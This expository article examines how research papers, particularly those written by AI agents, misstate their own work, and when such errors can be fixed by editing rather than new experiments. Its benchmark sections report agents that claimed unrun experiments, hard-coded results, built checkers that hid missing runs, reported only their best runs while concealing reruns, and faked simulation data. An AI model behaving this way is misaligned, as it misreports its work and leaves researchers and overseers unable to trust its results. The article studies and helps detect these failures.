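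Narrowing doesn't work if the paper's method needs the broader claim. Suppose researchers estimate the number of infected people in a city, N, by measuring the amount of virus in its sewage, V, and dividing by the amount that one infected person sheds, s:

N = V/s

The researchers take s, the amount an infected person sheds, from a study of hospital patients but describe it as the value for infected people in general. If most infected people shed a quarter as much as those patients, the true number of infections is four times the estimate. Adding "in hospital patients" makes the description accurate, but the method still requires a value for infected people in general, which the researchers have to find or measure.

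If their central claim is instead that infections doubled in a month, the error may not matter. The ratio of two estimates is

N₂/N₁ = (V₂/s)/(V₁/s) = V₂/V₁

so s cancels, provided that average shedding stayed the same. The researchers could then delete the estimates of total infections and keep the trend.

Narrowing a claim can make it true but leave the paper with nothing new, as with the optimisation theorem that holds only for convex functions. Similarly, a paper might propose a translation method for languages with little training data but test it only on French and German. If older methods translate those two just as well, the paper would need new experiments on languages with little training data.

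Claims that contradict their source need more care. The paper that cited the mouse study described the absence of hACE2 from the gut as consistent with its own findings. The mouse study reported the opposite, so an accurate citation would turn a point of agreement into a possible conflict that the paper has to explain. The paper's measurements could still be right, but the mouse study no longer supports them.

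It's unclear how often an unsupported citation threatens a paper's result. Baethge and Jergas mention an earlier study of citations to psychiatric articles, in which 21% of wrong quotations were rated as highly important to the paper's message, 74% as moderately important and 5% as negligible. They add that a wrong quotation doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper or even the claim it was meant to support, which may be true for other reasons.

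Automated audits do not yet help much in estimating how many of these errors authors could correct by narrowing a sentence. Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 1,453 citations; researchers had deliberately altered most of the incorrect ones. With reasoning switched on, the models scored well at separating correct from incorrect citations, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.92 to 0.97. Their scores were only 0.28 to 0.53 for recognising overgeneralisation and 0.19 to 0.43 for recognising partial support.

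### A published case: three focus groups

In a focus group, researchers interview several people together. A 2011 study of 220 papers that used focus groups found that the number of groups per paper ranged from 1 to 96, with a median of 5. The study did not recommend a number. Yet a later article, quoted by Liu and colleagues, cited it to support conducting three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies".

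This mistake is common. The researchers who conducted the 2011 study later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% had presented its description of what researchers do as a statement of what they should do. Peters and Chin-Yee observed a similar change from findings to advice in language models.

A reader can apply the test of dependence by crossing out the claim that anyone recommended three groups. The interviews still took place, and the transcripts still show what the participants said. If the article's central claim is that certain concerns came up in these groups, the authors can correct the error by deleting the claim about a recommendation and giving their real reason for stopping at three. They could keep the reference as a description of common practice, but readers would then learn that three is below the median. The article cites a second source for the same sentence,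 and if that source does recommend three groups, the authors need only remove the first citation.

The repair takes more work if the central claim is that the groups revealed all the main concerns of, say, hospital nurses. The number of groups then matters, because a fourth might have raised something new. The authors could check their transcripts to see whether the third group had added anything to the first two. If it hadn't, that analysis would give the claim some support and could replace the citation without new interviews. If the third group had raised several new concerns, the authors would have to hold more groups or claim only to have found some of the nurses' concerns. The narrower article could still be worth publishing if little was known about the subject.

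## Papers that describe work that was not done

A paper can misdescribe its own research even if it cites every source accurately. It may report an experiment that nobody ran, describe a method that the code doesn't implement, or present the best of several runs as the only one. Authors can correct some of these errors by describing what they did, but other errors leave the central claim without evidence until somebody does the missing work.

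Most of the evidence comes from agent-written papers, because researchers can compare them with the agents' code and logs.

### Fifteen problems set by scientists

The most detailed comparison is the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the source of the 84% failure rate given earlier. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Some tasks require a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. Claude Opus 5 drafted instructions and grading criteria from the scientists' answers, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts.

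Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, could search the internet, and had no time limit. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess whether its work was complete, for up to five rounds. The agents ran for a total of 1,943 hours, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the failures.

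The agents submitted a paper, code and logs, and a judge built on GPT-6 Astra checked them against a list of criteria. The integrity criteria cover anything that would make a paper untrustworthy regardless of its findings, such as a number that contradicts the logs. Other criteria cover whether the agent supplied the required files and whether the research met the scientist's conditions. The agents had been told about these requirements, including that every number in the paper had to trace to a log entry. The judge graded each paper four times, and a paper passed a criterion only if at least three of the four gradings agreed that it did.

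Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check and 134 were incomplete. None met all of the scientist's conditions for success, so none passed the benchmark.

The judge's integrity verdicts are fairly stable. In a test on 52 of the papers, all four gradings gave the same verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% for a judge built on Claude Opus 5.5. Scientists also read three agent-written papers each, and the judge's assessments matched all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had met its goal, but this comparison didn't cover the integrity verdicts. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and got the best results, which could have skewed the ranking if models favour their own work. However, a second judge from another company also ranked OpenAI's agents highest as a group.

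### Seven kinds of failure and their repairs

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven overlapping categories but didn't measure how much work each failure would take to repair. The last two columns of this table are therefore inferences from what the categories mean, and individual papers could be easier or harder to repair.

| Failure | Papers | Least work that might be enough | When it takes more |
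|---|---|---|---|
| The paper and its code disagree | 90 | Describe what the code does | The central claim is about the method described |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Use the recorded numbers | The correct numbers reverse the result |
| The paper falsely claims completed work | 68 | Delete the claim | The central claim needs the missing work |
| The agent used held-out data in development | 23 | Discard the result and test on new data | No new data exist |
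| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 | Reword them | A fair comparison needs a new run |
| Baseline results are wrong | 15 | Restore the right numbers | Nobody has a reliable baseline result |
| Hard-coded results appear as computed ones | 2 | Run the computation | The computed result contradicts the claim |

The counts total 304, an average of 2.7 categories per failing paper. They don't cover every failure, because GPT-6 Astra had four failing papers but only two entries in the table.

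When a paper and its code disagree, the results come from what the code did. Correcting the description is enough if the method that ran is still worth reporting. In one of the published agent logs, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a paper that described molecules using 27 features, but a table in the appendix listed only 17. The agent had added ten features partway through without updating the table, which it had already declared complete. It eventually noticed and added the missing features to the table.

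Correcting the description is not enough if the paper's central claim is about the method that the code left out. In one of the 15 problems, the agent has to take a formula for the forces between atoms and replace an improvised curve in it with one that has a physical justification. Suppose a paper describes the new curve but its code still uses the old one. Changing the text to match the code would make the paper accurate but leave it with nothing new. The agent would have to implement the new curve and run every experiment again.

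Claims of work that nobody did can also be either correctable or fatal to the result. Suppose a paper on noise in quantum hardware reports tests of an algorithm at noise levels of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. The algorithm works up to 2% and fails at 4%, but nobody ran the test at 3%, which the paper reports as a failure. If the central claim is that the algorithm tolerates 2% noise, the author can delete the invented test and the claim still stands. If the claim is that the algorithm breaks down between 2% and 3%, deleting the test widens the range to between 2% and 4%. That may still be a useful result, and one more run could narrow the range again.

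Hard-coded results are values that someone typed into a program instead of computing them. The logs contain no correct value to replace them with, so the author has to run the computation or remove the result. Both papers with this fault came from open-weight models, as did 12 of the 15 with wrong baseline results.

The exact number of papers that editing alone could correct can't be determined because the categories overlap. The three failures most likely to require new computation are false claims of completed work, contaminated test data and hard-coded results. Based on the counts for each agent, between 22 and 46 of the 114 failing papers have none of these. Some of the others could probably be corrected without new experiments by deleting a claim the paper doesn't need.

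In 128 of the 135 submissions, the judge found required files or records inadequate. The required records include the log of each training run and a dated plan written before the final tests. If a number in the paper is wrong and the log with the correct number is missing, the author has to repeat the run to correct it.

### What the strict rule does to the pass rate

A paper passes the integrity check only if it meets every criterion. If meeting at least 90% of them were enough, 31 papers would pass instead of 21.

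| Agent | Average share of integrity criteria met | Papers meeting all | Papers meeting at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 54.4% to 66.5% | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

When a paper must meet every criterion to pass, small differences in the share of criteria an agent meets produce large differences in its pass rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 integrity verdicts across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper. If failures were independent, an agent that met 97.8% of the criteria on average would meet all 18 in about 67% of its papers. At 88.7% the figure is 12%, and at 66.5% it is less than 0.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent at 88.7%, had an actual pass rate of 40%, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of its papers.

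With 18 criteria, the 90% rule allows exactly one failure, since 17 out of 18 is 94% and 16 out of 18 is 89%. It would therefore pass a paper that mislabelled one setting, but also a paper whose only fault was training on its test data. Neither threshold separates papers that authors can correct from papers whose result is invalid. A better rule would be based on whether the central claim depends on the failed criterion.

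The choice of threshold makes no difference for the other six agents. They failed about a third or more of the criteria on average, so their papers didn't fail because of a single technicality.

### Older benchmarks and newer agents

*MLR-Bench* (2025) found that coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" experimental results in about 80% of cases, using 201 tasks drawn from workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. People often quote this figure for invented results, but it also counts results from faulty experiments, so it can't show how many of the papers needed new work. The figure describes agents from early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest.

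The 80% rate in 2025 and the 84% rate in 2026 are weak evidence that agents haven't improved, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and criteria, and the second rate averages over agents with very different records. Claude Opus 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, while its successor, Opus 5.5, failed on 11. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on nine and GPT-6 Astra on four.

Differences between agents were just as large in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, where each of three agents wrote 39 computer science papers. People compared the papers with the agents' files and found numbers that didn't match the recorded results in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The study calls these numbers fabricated, but a real number copied from the wrong file would also be counted as fabricated.

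The study also reports a "plan/execution mismatch" when the experiments leave out part of the original plan. Researchers often drop part of a plan, and this is a defect in the paper only if it reports the dropped part as done or if its central claim depends on that part.

These mismatches are hard to detect from the text. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR 2025. Reviewers that could also open the code and logs scored the three agents' papers 0.42 to 0.86 points lower. These were different AI reviewers, so access to the files may not explain the whole difference.

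### How unfinished work gets reported as complete

Claude Fable 5, one of the agents in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, wrote a program to check that its experiments were complete, but the program did not detect that four were missing. The agent had planned to test four families of functions at two settings of a parameter, 6 and 7. The script that launched the experiments included these families only at 7. The agent then built its checker from the script's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The checker correctly reported that 41 of 41 listed runs were complete, but the list omitted the four planned runs at 6.

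The agent kept relying on this checker in later reviews of its work. A checker built from the plan would have found only 41 of the 45 planned runs. Running the missing four would make the claim of completeness true. If the central claim doesn't need them, the author could instead state that the paper tests these families at only one setting.

Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake when checking its text. It searched its paper for words such as "pending", "placeholder" and "TBD", found none, and reported that every check had passed. This kind of search can only find text that the agent forgot to finish, so it misses finished sentences that are false.

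The researchers examined the logs behind 64 papers to see how common such behaviour is. An AI agent proposed examples of three habits, and three people checked each example.

- In 58 cases, the agent accepted weak checks as proof that its work was complete or correct.
- In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a worse solution instead of fixing it.
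- In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

These counts come from an earlier set of 105 papers, apparently 15 from each of seven agents. The text describes the sample as covering all nine agents, but the table of cases contains none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Only three agents had any papers that passed the integrity check, and these are two of them, so the counts probably overstate how often the best agents behave this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the third agent with passing papers, accepted weak checks in six of its 12 cases, while the other six agents did so in all 52 of theirs. Another passage still describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with passing papers, presumably because the researchers wrote it before they added the two newer agents.

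Sometimes the honest choice is to report that the work fell short. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method for modelling materials that beat the baseline in one test but did worse when fitted to the full dataset and on all three additional materials. The agent acknowledged these results and made them the focus of the paper. Such a paper doesn't meet the scientist's requirements because the method isn't good enough, but it can still describe the work accurately. A reader could cite it as evidence that the approach doesn't work well.

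### Selective reporting

A paper can mislead by leaving out the runs that went badly, even if every experiment in it is real and every number is correct. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clear example from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

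Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. Luck inflates the best of several scores, as it did for the 20 versions of a model in the worked example. The agents' logs show that both recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye consider it unclear to what extent this was intentional cheating.

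On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers excluded the part that broke the rules of the task and compared methods after similar training times. Selective reporting accounts for only part of the drop, because Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

This kind of error can be very easy to correct if the logs survive. Suppose the baseline scores 60.0 and five runs of a new method score 58.9, 59.6, 60.1, 60.4 and 61.5. Reporting only the best run gives an improvement of 1.5 points. The average of all five is 60.1, an improvement of 0.1, with a standard error of about 0.4. The author can correct the paper in minutes without running any new experiments, but the corrected numbers no longer support the claim that the method works.

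The write-ups also described the agents' new mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they were based on. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, later got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, and it didn't mention that either. Crediting the earlier work would correct such a paper if its central claim is only that the score went up, but if its claimed contribution is a new idea, the correction would remove that contribution.

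Selective reporting is also easy in statistics, where researchers can choose which data to exclude and which variables to control for. If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 5% chance of being statistically significant at the usual level. The formula given earlier for invented references gives a 51% chance of at least one significant result from 14 independent analyses, and a 64% chance from 20. The real chance is lower because analyses of the same data usually give related results, but agents can try far more analyses than a person would.

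Reviewers often can't tell from a finished report whether other reasonable analyses would have reached a different conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. Even so, 86% of the reports passed an AI review of their methods, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. The experts weren't necessarily wrong, because each analysis was usually defensible on its own, but each report showed only one of many reasonable analyses.

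Agents' assurances aren't reliable either. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found that agents sometimes strongly selected which results to report while claiming that they hadn't, and at other times didn't select. Some also adjusted their results for the number of tests. The simplest adjustment multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of analyses, so p = 0.01 from the best of ten becomes 0.10. This works only if the count includes the analyses that the agent ran but didn't report.

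If the agent kept no record of those analyses, the author can't make this correction from the logs. The same study proposes running the agent many times and using the differences between the runs to estimate how it selects results. The author then doesn't need to know why the agent chose a particular analysis, but has to pay for the extra runs.

Published research by humans shows similar patterns. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse empirical papers. In one paper, the agents examined several ways of choosing the sample, and only the published one gave a significant result. In five papers, the data didn't support an explicit statement that the findings were robust. The study cautions that none of this establishes selective reporting or the researchers' intent, since they could have chosen their sample for good reasons before seeing any results.

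Authors can repair selective reporting by adding what they left out, if they did the work. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five agent-written drafts whose numbers a reviewer reproduced by rerunning the code. Even so, one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and omitted planned conditions that had given different results. After the review, the agents added omitted conditions and rewrote their abstracts, and in one draft they reported that they had not established the improvement they were looking for. Nobody reviewed the final versions, so the revisions may not have fixed everything.

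### When test data leak into development

In 23 papers from the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the agents developed their methods using held-out data that they should have kept for the final test. Each of the nine agents produced at least one such paper. Rewriting the description can disclose the problem, but it can't supply the missing test on unused data.

A small leak can produce a large error. If a share c of the test questions also appeared in the training data and the model gets all of those right, its reported score is

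c + (1 − c)p

where p is its accuracy on the other questions. With p = 70% and c = 10%, the reported score is 73%. A tenth of the test is enough to create a three-point lead over a baseline that also scores 70%.

The authors can correct this score if they know which questions leaked and kept the model's answer to each one. They can drop those questions for both methods and recalculate without any new training. The smaller test gives a less precise score, and they should check that the remaining questions aren't unusually easy or hard.

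If the authors used the whole test set to guide their decisions, no list of unused test questions exists. Suppose an agent tries a design, looks at the test score, changes the design and repeats this 30 times. Retraining the final design and testing it on the same data wouldn't help, because the agent chose the design for its score on those questions. The authors need test data that influenced none of the 30 decisions.

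How hard it is to get new data depends on the field. An author who tests a method on simulated plasma can often generate new simulations in a few hours. A medical researcher who has already used the records of every patient with a rare disease may have to wait years for more. Until then, the researcher can only withdraw the affected result and keep any claims that have other support.

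## Numbers taken from the wrong experiment

In 85 of the 135 agent-written papers from the benchmark described above, at least one reported number contradicted the agent's own records. The agent may have copied a real result from the wrong line of a file, although people often call such numbers fabricated. A copying error is usually much easier to correct than a result from an experiment that nobody ran.

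### Misattributed, untraced and invented numbers

A misattributed number is one that the research produced but the paper reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. An untraced number appears in none of the available records. A reader can call a number invented only with evidence of where it came from, such as a line of code that sets it by hand.

| Kind | What the records show | Least work to correct it |
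|---|---|---|
| Misattributed | The value belongs to something else | Look up the right value |
| Untraced | The value is missing | Recover the record, recalculate the value from saved results, or rerun the experiment |
| Invented | No measurement or calculation produced the value | Run the experiment for the first time |

The table applies only when the right value exists. If a paper gives an average over three runs but the number comes from only one, the authors can calculate the average only if they saved the results of the other two.

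An untraced number can be correct. If the files record errors of 0.12 and 0.15, an author may write that the first method's error is 20% lower, although no file contains that percentage. An agent can also recall a fact from its training. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which covers AI agents for the earth sciences, describes an answer that put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The distance was not in the data supplied to the agent, but it was roughly right.

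The same source also describes agents that filled variables with random numbers when a download failed, and named them as if they held the output of a scientific model. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a writing agent tended to make up results when feedback on its draft called for experiments it had no data for. Telling it not to invent data stopped this only when it also had enough correct information about the experiments.

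Some audits count all these cases together. The 77% rate given earlier for Kimi Code, from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, even includes papers whose stated settings differ from those in the code.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to separate misattributed numbers from missing ones. They started with the benchmark's 540 released judgments, four for each paper. Of those judgments, 450 ended in an integrity failure. Of the 2,376 combined verdicts on individual criteria, 469 were failures.

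Most failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what was done. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matched the text and 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Papers failed only 1% of the criteria on hard-coded values.

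The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. They found the right source for 158 of them. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as the value of something else, and the remaining six had no source in the files. Some of the six came from earlier literature or looked like calculations that the agent never saved, and the researchers could not show that any were invented.

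Eighty-nine percent of the 53 unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the files. By design, the sample included extra numbers that an automated checker had approved, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

| Reported as | What the files give for that value |
|---|---|
| A new method's fidelity, 0.9992 (a measure of accuracy in quantum computing) | The fidelity of the baseline |
| A proposed encoder's error, 0.045 | The standard deviation of a different run |
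| An average error over three runs | The error of a single run |
| A control's error, 0.144 | The error of a different method |
| A multiplier for the number of quantum operations, 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

A second person independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 93.8% of them. However, both were on the research team, and when the first labeller relabelled 20 numbers from the earlier part of the study, only 75% of the labels stayed the same.

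The four-in-five figure has a more serious weakness, because the files contain so many values that a wrong number will often match one by chance. To measure this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 1,351 reported numbers and added seven to the last digit of each. About 88% of these deliberately wrong numbers still matched something in the files. So even if the agents had invented every unsupported number, the labellers might have found nearly as many of them in the files.

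The timer reading looks like a chance match. The baseline's fidelity is better evidence of a copying mistake because it measures the same quantity as the number in the paper. The researchers report only a few matches to unrelated lines, so misattribution probably explains most of the 47 cases, but the true share could be well below four in five.

### How the checker traces a number

Searching the files for a value is a poor test because wrong numbers often match some other value there. In the labelled samples, a plain search accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that had no proper source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the label on the recorded value. It is an ordinary program with no language model, and it works in four steps.

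1. It extracts the numbers from the paper, along with the surrounding text or the table's row label, column header and caption. It also collects the values in the agent's result files and logs, but ignores code and notes, because a number in an agent's notes isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
2. It looks for recorded values that round to the reported one. A reported value v with d decimal places matches a recorded value u if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d). For percentages, it also tries 100u, so that 8.04% can match 0.0804.
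3. It scores how well the words agree. If C is the set of content words around the number in the paper and E is the set attached to the recorded value, the score is |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|). The best match must score at least 0.12.
4. It repeats the search with up to ten false values close to the real one, called decoys. For a number with four decimal places, these differ from it by 0.0002, 0.0004 and so on up to 0.0010 in each direction. The checker certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy.

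Suppose a number in the paper has eight content words around it and the recorded value has five attached to it. If they share one word, the score is 1/√(12 × 8), or 0.10, which is too low. If they share two, it is 2/√(11 × 8), or 0.21, which is enough.

The decoys guard against a different mistake, accepting a match that occurs by chance. A large table of similar results might contain nearly every value between 0.80 and 0.90 under much the same label. A wrong number would then match a value with a fitting label, but so would its decoys, so the checker would not certify the number.

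One agent wrote that half-chain entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. Two recorded values round to 0.8749. The better match is 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" in the file, with a score of 0.38. None of the decoys, which run from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high, so the checker certified the number. The labellers also judged it correct.

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that converts raw sensor data into a more useful form. This value matched 24 entries, so a plain search would have accepted it. The best match, a training setting, scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker did not certify it. The labellers agreed that the number was misattributed. The researchers had set the threshold before labelling any numbers, so they could not have chosen it to fit this case.

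### What a certificate is worth

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those 85 were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). In the papers the researchers had set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. But the checker certified only 23% of the results in those papers, after correcting for how the sample was chosen.

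Of the 126 results the checker didn't certify, 80 were still traceable, so a missing certificate usually didn't indicate an error. The checker often missed these results because a sentence contained several numbers, which weakened the match between words, or because another entry scored higher.

A language model recognises more of the traceable numbers than the checker does, but it also accepts more of the unsupported ones. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same excerpts that the labellers saw, it recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted only seven of all 53 unsupported numbers. The two methods work well together. On 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

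The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark papers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. They argue that the gap comes from differences in how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers for Sol and about half for the other agents.

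That can't be the full explanation. If 92% of the certified numbers in Astra's papers are traceable, the checker must have found at least 70% of the traceable numbers there (0.76 × 0.92), compared with 34% to 39% in the labelled samples after weighting. Some agents probably label their results more clearly, which makes the same kind of number easier to trace. The low 14% rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore weak evidence that its numbers are wrong. But the official judge had only about 2.4 traceability criteria per paper, so Opus 5.5's good score there is also weak evidence about its less prominent numbers.

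The checker also can't detect when an agent has invented the data in a results file. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published physics papers, describes an agent that wrote most of a simulation of a quantum material and then bypassed it. The agent's plotting scripts generated the data from a simple formula with typed-in constants, and some results were wrong by orders of magnitude. If a paper quoted those values, the checker could find them under the right label and certify them. Someone would have to read the code to discover that no simulation had produced them.

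The checker also misses errors in whole numbers, which it skips to avoid matching years and counts. It would not examine the 30 and 14 items in the invented robustness check from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, or the claim of 400 rounds of training.

### How far the failure rate depends on the judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers to check whether its verdicts would match those of the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. Claude had the same instructions and criteria but ran in different software. It passed 12 of the papers, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Their verdicts differed on eight papers, seven of which only Claude passed.

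The gap is much smaller for individual criteria. On average, a paper failed about 16% of the criteria under the official judge and 11% under the second. Under the all-or-nothing rule, this difference doubled the number of passes.

The 84% failure rate might therefore have been much lower with the other judge, which passed seven of the 24 papers that the official judge had failed and five of the six that the official judge had passed. At the same rates, the other judge would pass about 51 of all 135 papers, for a failure rate of about 62%. Because the sample was so small, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The 30 papers were also not selected at random.

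Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue against this because each judge was highly consistent with itself, but the second judge graded only four of the 30 papers more than once. Lee and colleagues found 69.2% consistency for their Opus 5.5 judge, so any of the single grades given to the other 26 papers could easily have gone the other way.

Nobody has established which judge is more accurate, because no human expert reviewed the 438 criteria on which the two disagreed. Their rankings are more reliable than their pass rates. Both found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, more in papers by Anthropic's, and the most in papers by open-weight agents.

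The second judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the difference between developers could be due to chance. In addition, OpenAI's agents failed only 3.5% of the criteria under the official judge, so a more lenient judge could raise their scores only slightly.

### Checks that need only the paper

Psychology researchers were automatically checking the numbers in papers before language models could write papers. They did this without the original data or logs, by testing whether a paper's numbers were consistent with each other.

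A paper normally reports a p-value together with a test statistic and its degrees of freedom, which reflect the sample size. The program statcheck recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers. For example, a two-sided test with t = 1.80 and 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.08. If the paper reports p = 0.03, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and the result may not be statistically significant.

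In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers containing these p-values had at least one that was inconsistent, and one in eight had an inconsistency that may have changed the statistical conclusion. The corresponding rates per p-value were 9.7% and 1.4%, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*.

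Some of those flags may be false alarms. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) points out that the program is likely to flag p-values properly adjusted for the number of tests, while it passes papers that should have made the adjustment and didn't. It also reads only certain formats and skips results it can't interpret, and *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) argues that these omissions are reason enough not to use it.

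Another check, the GRIM test, detects averages that are impossible for the number of people in a study. Suppose 20 people each give a whole-number rating and the paper reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so either the reported average or the number of people must be wrong.

Neither check would catch most of the misattributed numbers in the agent-written papers. A fidelity of 0.9992 is possible for the new method and consistent with the rest of the paper, so a reader could learn that it belongs to the baseline only by checking the records.

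### When the right number reverses the result

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution calls for better records and reporting tools, while invention calls for detection and sanctions. That is sensible advice about how to treat the people or agents responsible, but readers can't use it to judge whether the result still holds, because even an honest copying mistake can hide a failed experiment.

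In the table above, a control's reported error of 0.144 really belonged to another method. Suppose the paper's proposed method has an error of 0.130, so that it appears to beat the control by 0.014. The effect of the correction depends on what the control's own log contains:

| Control's recorded error | Proposed method's lead after the correction | Effect on the claim that it beats the control |
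|---|---|---|
| 0.160 | 0.030 | Stronger |
| 0.135 | 0.005 | Weaker, and perhaps within the range of chance |
| 0.120 | −0.010 | False |

Each of these corrections takes minutes, but the third invalidates the central claim if the paper is about beating the control.

The mistaken fidelity could do even more damage. Suppose a paper's central claim is that its method works within the limits of real quantum hardware without losing accuracy compared with an unrestricted baseline. If the reported 0.9992 is the baseline's fidelity, the paper has compared the baseline with itself. The claim would be nearly intact if the new method's recorded fidelity were 0.9991. But at 0.9960, the method would fall short of perfect fidelity by 0.0040, five times the baseline's shortfall of 0.0008.

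The study didn't measure how often a correction would reverse a comparison, how many of the 47 misattributed numbers supported a central claim, or how often the right value was in the files. The four-in-five figure therefore can't be read as the share of unsupported numbers that authors could correct without affecting the result.

As a rough comparison, the psychology rates given above mean that about one inconsistent p-value in seven was wrong by enough to change whether the result counted as significant. Errors in agents' numbers could be more or less harmful than this, because a comparison between two methods has no fixed threshold like the one for p-values. Nuijten and colleagues also found that these serious inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, possibly because researchers are more likely to recheck a number that disappoints them. If agents do the same,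 corrections will weaken claims more often than they strengthen them.

The number of errors matters too. Since a plain search accepts nearly everything, its precision of 69% to 77% in the two labelled samples is close to the share of results that were traceable. This implies that a quarter to a third of the results in these papers had no proper source. The 99 papers the researchers checked contain an average of 147 numbers each, so a typical paper might need 35 to 50 corrections, though GPT-6 Astra's papers probably need far fewer. Authors who find one misattributed number should check the others before deciding that a correction is enough.

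The safest repair is to regenerate every table and figure from the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values automatically instead of retyping them would prevent most of the errors they found. But agents often do this already, and an automatic link can still point to the wrong run. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes attaching each claim to its specific evidence, so that a reviewer can list the claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support. Its example is a paper that claims a gain of 4.2 percentage points when the logged gain is smaller or zero. If the logged gain is 2 points, the authors can correct the number and keep a weaker result, but if it is zero, they have no improvement to report.

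## Flawed derivations and proofs

A theorem has no measurements or logs behind it, so the written proof is usually the only evidence for it. If a reviewer objects to a step because it is false, the paper may need a new proof. If the step is true but badly explained, an extra sentence may be enough.

### Four verdicts on a doubtful step

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish four verdicts a reviewer can reach. The table illustrates them with a proof that needs a function f to be bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed limits. The definitions come from the audit, but the examples and the last column don't.

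| Verdict | What the reviewer has established | Example | What the authors must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed error | A statement is false, an inference is invalid, or a counterexample exists | The proof says f is bounded because it is continuous for 0 < x < 1, but 1/x is continuous there and has no upper limit | Find another reason why f is bounded, or another proof |
| Unresolved proof gap | A necessary step has too little justification to check | The proof says f is bounded "by standard estimates", and the reviewer can't find any that apply | Supply the argument, if there is one |
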